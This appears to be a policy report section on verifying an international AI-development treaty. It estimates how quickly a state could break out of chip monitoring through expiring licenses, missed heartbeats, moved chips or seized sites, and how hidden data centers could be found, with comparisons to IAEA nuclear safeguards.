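Licenses work best here because the authority can respond without entering the site. For example, porby would withhold authorization from any owner who blocked an audit. This fails if the host has broken the license check, which is easier to do in a building that no inspector can enter. But the verifier might see signs of this from outside, using the power and heat readings that Scher and Thiergart suggest for confirming a shutdown. If our data center still drew 13 megawatts after its last license should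 have expired, the owner would need to explain why.

A refusal is harder to blame on an accident than silence is, but it doesn't prove cheating, since honest governments also keep foreigners out of intelligence sites. If cheating governments always refuse and honest ones refuse 10% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds of cheating by 10. If honest governments refuse 80% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.25. Refusal is therefore strong evidence of cheating at a commercial data center but weak evidence at a site where the host never agreed to admit anyone.

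An automatic penalty would also invite abuse. In the fishing dispute, State A could demand a tour of State B's most secret site, expecting a refusal, and then use it to justify stopping State B's licenses. States could prevent this by agreeing in advance on the checks that each secret site will accept, such as a sealed roll-call device and returned chips instead of a tour. A government would then have a much weaker excuse for refusing a check it had chosen itself.

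## How soon a breakout would be noticed

Suppose State B has a second data center with 100,000 H100-class chips, ten times as many as the first, and its government decides to use them for a forbidden training run. The breakout time is the shortest time in which State B could finish the run. Other states need time to notice, find out what happened, agree on a response and carry it out. If that takes longer than the breakout time, State B could finish the model before they've carried out their response.

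### How long the forbidden work takes

Most proposed limits on training are totals of arithmetic operations. An H100-class chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. If the chips achieve 40% of their top speed, all of them together do

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a first ceiling of 10^25. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two others set a limit, both at 10^27.

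| Limit on one training run | Proposed by | Breakout time with 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | Nobody (for comparison) | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | Two other proposals | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

The real times could be shorter. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that an H100 does about twice as much useful work per second, because developers can train with less precise numbers. The draft treaty's figures imply 2.5 times as much. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, and 100,000 chips could do that many operations in 42 minutes.

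A state can cross a limit without building anything dangerous, though. The draft treaty sets its limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so State B could pass the limit and still have nothing new. If the danger began at 10^26 operations, other states would have 29 days to respond instead of seven hours. A low limit gives them that extra time, but it also bans a lot of harmless training.

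### From missed heartbeat to action

If the chips only report, the work they can do before somebody stops them is

speed × (check-in interval + grace period + investigation + political decision + action).

Suppose the chips send a heartbeat once a day, the grace period is three days, and State B cuts the cable just after a heartbeat. The last three durations in the table are guesses.

| Stage | Length | Days since the cable was cut | Operations so far |
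|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next heartbeat | 1 day | 1 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Grace period | 3 days | 4 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Investigation | 3 days | 7 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Political decision | 14 days | 21 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Action | 7 days | 28 | 9.7 × 10^25 |

The verifier's alarm comes after four days, when State B has already passed Al Ramiah and colleagues' ceiling. State B could also avoid the alarm altogether by finishing a run of 10^25 operations in 2.9 days, then reconnecting the cable and blaming a broken router. A verifier with a three-day grace period therefore has to ask what the chips did during every gap, including gaps too short to trigger the alarm.

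Even hourly heartbeats with no grace period would cut the 28 days by only four, and they would set off far more false alarms. Most of the delay comes from people deciding what to do, and two weeks may be optimistic. When Russia developed a missile that violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States did not make an accusation until about five years after development began, according to Baker. It may have been impossible to identify the missile as a violation until late in its testing, which would explain part of the delay. But chips that stop reporting are also ambiguous evidence, and State B will have an explanation ready.

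States could save time by agreeing in advance on what they will do after a given number of days. The response would also have to stop the chips, because State B might finish the training run even under severe sanctions. Aarne and Petrie largely assume that some form of retaliation would deter any violation that others can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis.

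### What an expiring license changes

With expiring licenses, the most that State B can do is

speed × allowance left on the chips.

A one-day allowance caps the work at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 8.6 × 10^24 at the draft treaty's higher estimate of chip speed. Both are below a ceiling of 10^25, but even the lower figure is more than three times the draft treaty's own limit of 10^24. To stay below that limit, the allowance would have to be under seven hours, and many genuine outages last longer. Petrie's example license of 6.8 days would permit 2.4 × 10^25 operations, or twice that if every chip had a full spare license, and stockpiled licenses would add still more.

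State B could also spread the work over several outages. It could train for a day, save the half-finished model, reconnect, collect new licenses and repeat this a month later. Three such outages would give it 10^25 operations. This is another reason to make renewals depend on evidence of what the chips have been doing.

### Why the schedule has to keep getting tighter

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Parshall uses estimates that training efficiency now triples each year, and that a treaty restricting AI research would slow this to a factor of 1.5. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 operations to train today.

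| | Operations needed after three years | Breakout time with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 10^25 | 2.9 days |
| 1.5 times as efficient each year | 3.0 × 10^24 | 21 hours |
| 3 times as efficient each year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 hours |

A one-day license that prevents the run today would no longer prevent it in three years, even at the slower rate. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the limit on training regularly, using tests of what models can do. The same panel would need to revise license lengths and check-in intervals. The authority could shorten licenses by signing smaller ones, without new hardware, but honest sites would have less time each year to repair a cable. Governments are also unlikely to keep pace by making decisions 1.5 times faster every year.

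Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures the available time differently, by asking when a cheater would catch up with its rival. In his model, two countries pause AI development, and the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. Its rival has to discover this and restart its own program before the cheater draws level:

detection delay + time to restart < catch-up time.

A country that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the original six-month gap because a lagging country makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. But in the model both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A verifier that takes ten months to discover cheating would be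 fast enough in the first case but too slow in the other two.

Gan's estimates, in months, are more reassuring than the hours and days above, and they may be the better measure for a treaty that freezes development at the current frontier. However, they come from an illustrative scenario that assumes no delay for restarting. The 12 months shrink to 4.4 if the country behind has as many chips as the leader. A treaty that also stopped both sides from adding chips should remove most of the tightening in his model, but not the part that comes from better methods.

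### Cutting the cable, moving the chips or seizing the site

State B can take its 100,000 chips out of monitoring in three ways, and heartbeats are not equally useful against all of them.

If the violator cuts the cable and leaves the chips in place, training can start immediately. The verifier's first sign of trouble is the missing reports, and it still has to work through every step that follows. But the chips' location is known, so inspectors know where to go, satellites can check whether the cooling is still running, and a state that decides to act has a target.

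To move the chips, State B would have to unplug 12,500 servers with eight chips each, transport them, and reconnect and test them in a building with about 130 megawatts of power. Suppose that it has secretly prepared the building and the move takes 30 days. The heartbeats stop when the first rack loses power, so with daily heartbeats and a three-day grace period, the verifier would be alerted about 26 days before the chips can do any forbidden work. Missing heartbeats are most useful as a warning in this case. But other states must then find the new building, and if they don't, State B can train for as long as it likes. Expiring licenses help a great deal here, particularly if the chips lose their allowance when the power goes off.

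In an open seizure, soldiers enter the building or the government announces that it is leaving the treaty. The verifier already knows what has happened when the chips stop reporting, so there is no detection delay and nothing to investigate. Other states still have to decide and act, which takes 21 days on the assumptions above. Nuclear experts worry about a similar move. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes an analysis by Marvin Miller of how a state could take over an inspected enrichment plant and reconfigure it to make weapons-grade uranium. A centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours of such a change.

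| | Delay before training starts | Work before others act, if chips only report | Work with a one-day license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable cut | None | 9.7 × 10^25 in 28 days | Up to 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Chips moved | 30 days | None if others stop the new site within 30 days; otherwise 3.5 × 10^24 a day | None if the allowance is lost in the move; otherwise up to 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Open seizure | None | 7.3 × 10^25 in 21 days | Up to 3.5 × 10^24 |

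After a seizure, only the allowance left on the chips limits the work automatically. A government that plans ahead will seize the site just after a renewal, so the treaty's designers should assume that every chip has a full allowance and any spare it is entitled to. The last column also assumes that State B can't break the license check. Once State B holds the chips openly, it can put its best engineers on that problem for months. If they succeed after 60 days, the license has delayed the run by about 60 days, which is still much longer than the 21 days the other states need.

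### Looking for chips that have disappeared

If the chips have moved, the verifier's chances of finding them depend mainly on how many are together. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Cooling equipment is the main reason:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What the site looks like from above |
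|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Sites below the threshold will also be able to hold more computing power as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, so in three years a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s.

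Deliberate hiding makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but can't rule it out. They cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. After a theft from a monitored site, the verifier has a better starting point because it knows which chips are missing and where they were last.

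A hidden site also needs power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might supply a large site without using the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but that satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would probably detect the project during construction. Technicians would also struggle to reach broken servers. A mine would be easier to maintain, and the state could disguise the construction as mining.

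Small sites are easy to hide but slow. A site with 1,000 chips would need 9.5 months to perform 10^25 operations, though only 29 days to pass the draft treaty's limit. An owner could go faster by training one model across many small sites, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems for inspectors. Parshall calculates how many random inspections the United States would need to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such site within two years. In this calculation, each site has 16 chips and shares an electricity meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American business sites use enough power to hide one.

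| Size of the secret run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. In the worst case for inspectors, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take nearly 40,000 inspections a year, more than the roughly 30,000 that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out.

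Inspectors could skip many buildings if they had good data from the power grid. A 16-chip site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes, and stands out if it has its own meter. To find stolen power, the power company in British Columbia compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and it cut the theft by more than 80%. Much of the stolen power went to cannabis growers whose sites used roughly as much as a 16-chip site. But Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own country with meters it trusts. State B is unlikely to give a rival such data, or to give it honestly.

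People who know about the sites may talk. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that its owner could never be sure the technicians would keep quiet. That matches Parshall's calculation of almost 34,000 sites for a run of 10^27 operations on clusters that stay within the draft treaty's memory limit. But a run of 10^26 operations would need only 131 to 298 sites, and one or two technicians could keep 130 sites running. Electricians and the host businesses might still notice something, but far fewer people would have to keep quiet.

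All these searches are slow compared with a breakout. Parshall chose a target of two years because a secret run that takes much longer would be overtaken by one that started later with better methods. That target is sensible for a small hidden network, but too slow for 100,000 missing chips that could finish their work within days of being plugged in. The nuclear record also suggests that inspectors can't find secret sites alone. Baker finds that in three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites, it learned of them mainly from national intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, the inspectors had exceptional powers after a war.

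### Setting the interval the way the IAEA does

The IAEA decides how often to check a state's nuclear material by starting from the "conversion time", which is how long the state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. To be safe, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The conversion times below are from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals are from the 2001 edition.

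| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals can be longer for states where the IAEA is satisfied that nothing is hidden, and it now plans its checks more around each state as a whole.

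Cochran argued that the IAEA's one-month detection goal in the first row was too slow, because a state could have its bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He thought that estimate realistic because the United States made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He added that even a month was too short for diplomacy to stop the state. He also noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals required.

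An AI treaty could avoid this mistake by subtracting the response time first:

check-in interval + grace period ≤ breakout time − time to investigate, decide and act.

With a forbidden run of 10^25 operations and the 24 days assumed above for investigation, decision and action, this gives:

| Chips that could leave monitoring together | Breakout time | Left for interval and grace period |
|---|---|---|
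| 1,000 | 289 days | 265 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | Nothing |

So the IAEA's method also works for small and medium-sized sites. A verifier could check 1,000 chips every few months, much as the IAEA treats low-enriched uranium. For 10,000 chips, a daily heartbeat with three days' grace is just fast enough. But the verifier has to count all the chips that State B could use together, wherever they are. If State B can train one model across ten sites of 10,000 chips, and all ten stop reporting on the same night, they could be nearly as capable as a single site of 100,000.

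The comparison is weaker in other respects. The computing needed to train a given model falls every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, so a treaty body would have to keep recalculating its intervals. A training run also produces a working model long before it ends, and that model may already be useful, whereas an unfinished bomb is not.

The IAEA also plans for a chosen probability of detection, and the 2001 glossary gives 90% as "high" and 20% as "low". A low probability can be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery in time makes cheating no better than complying, because a cheater who is caught loses the benefits of cooperation. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so states that fear a single successful breakout would want a probability closer to 90%.

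A verifier could treat an overdue heartbeat the way the IAEA treats a missed inspection goal. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that missing a goal isn't in itself evidence that a state has diverted anything, but it means inspectors can no longer say that the state hasn't.

No check-in interval is short enough for 100,000 chips. The other states would have to agree on their response beforehand and carry it out within about two days, or the treaty would have to use licenses with an allowance of less than 2.9 days. The treaty could also keep that many chips from working together, for example with the slow links between small groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest.
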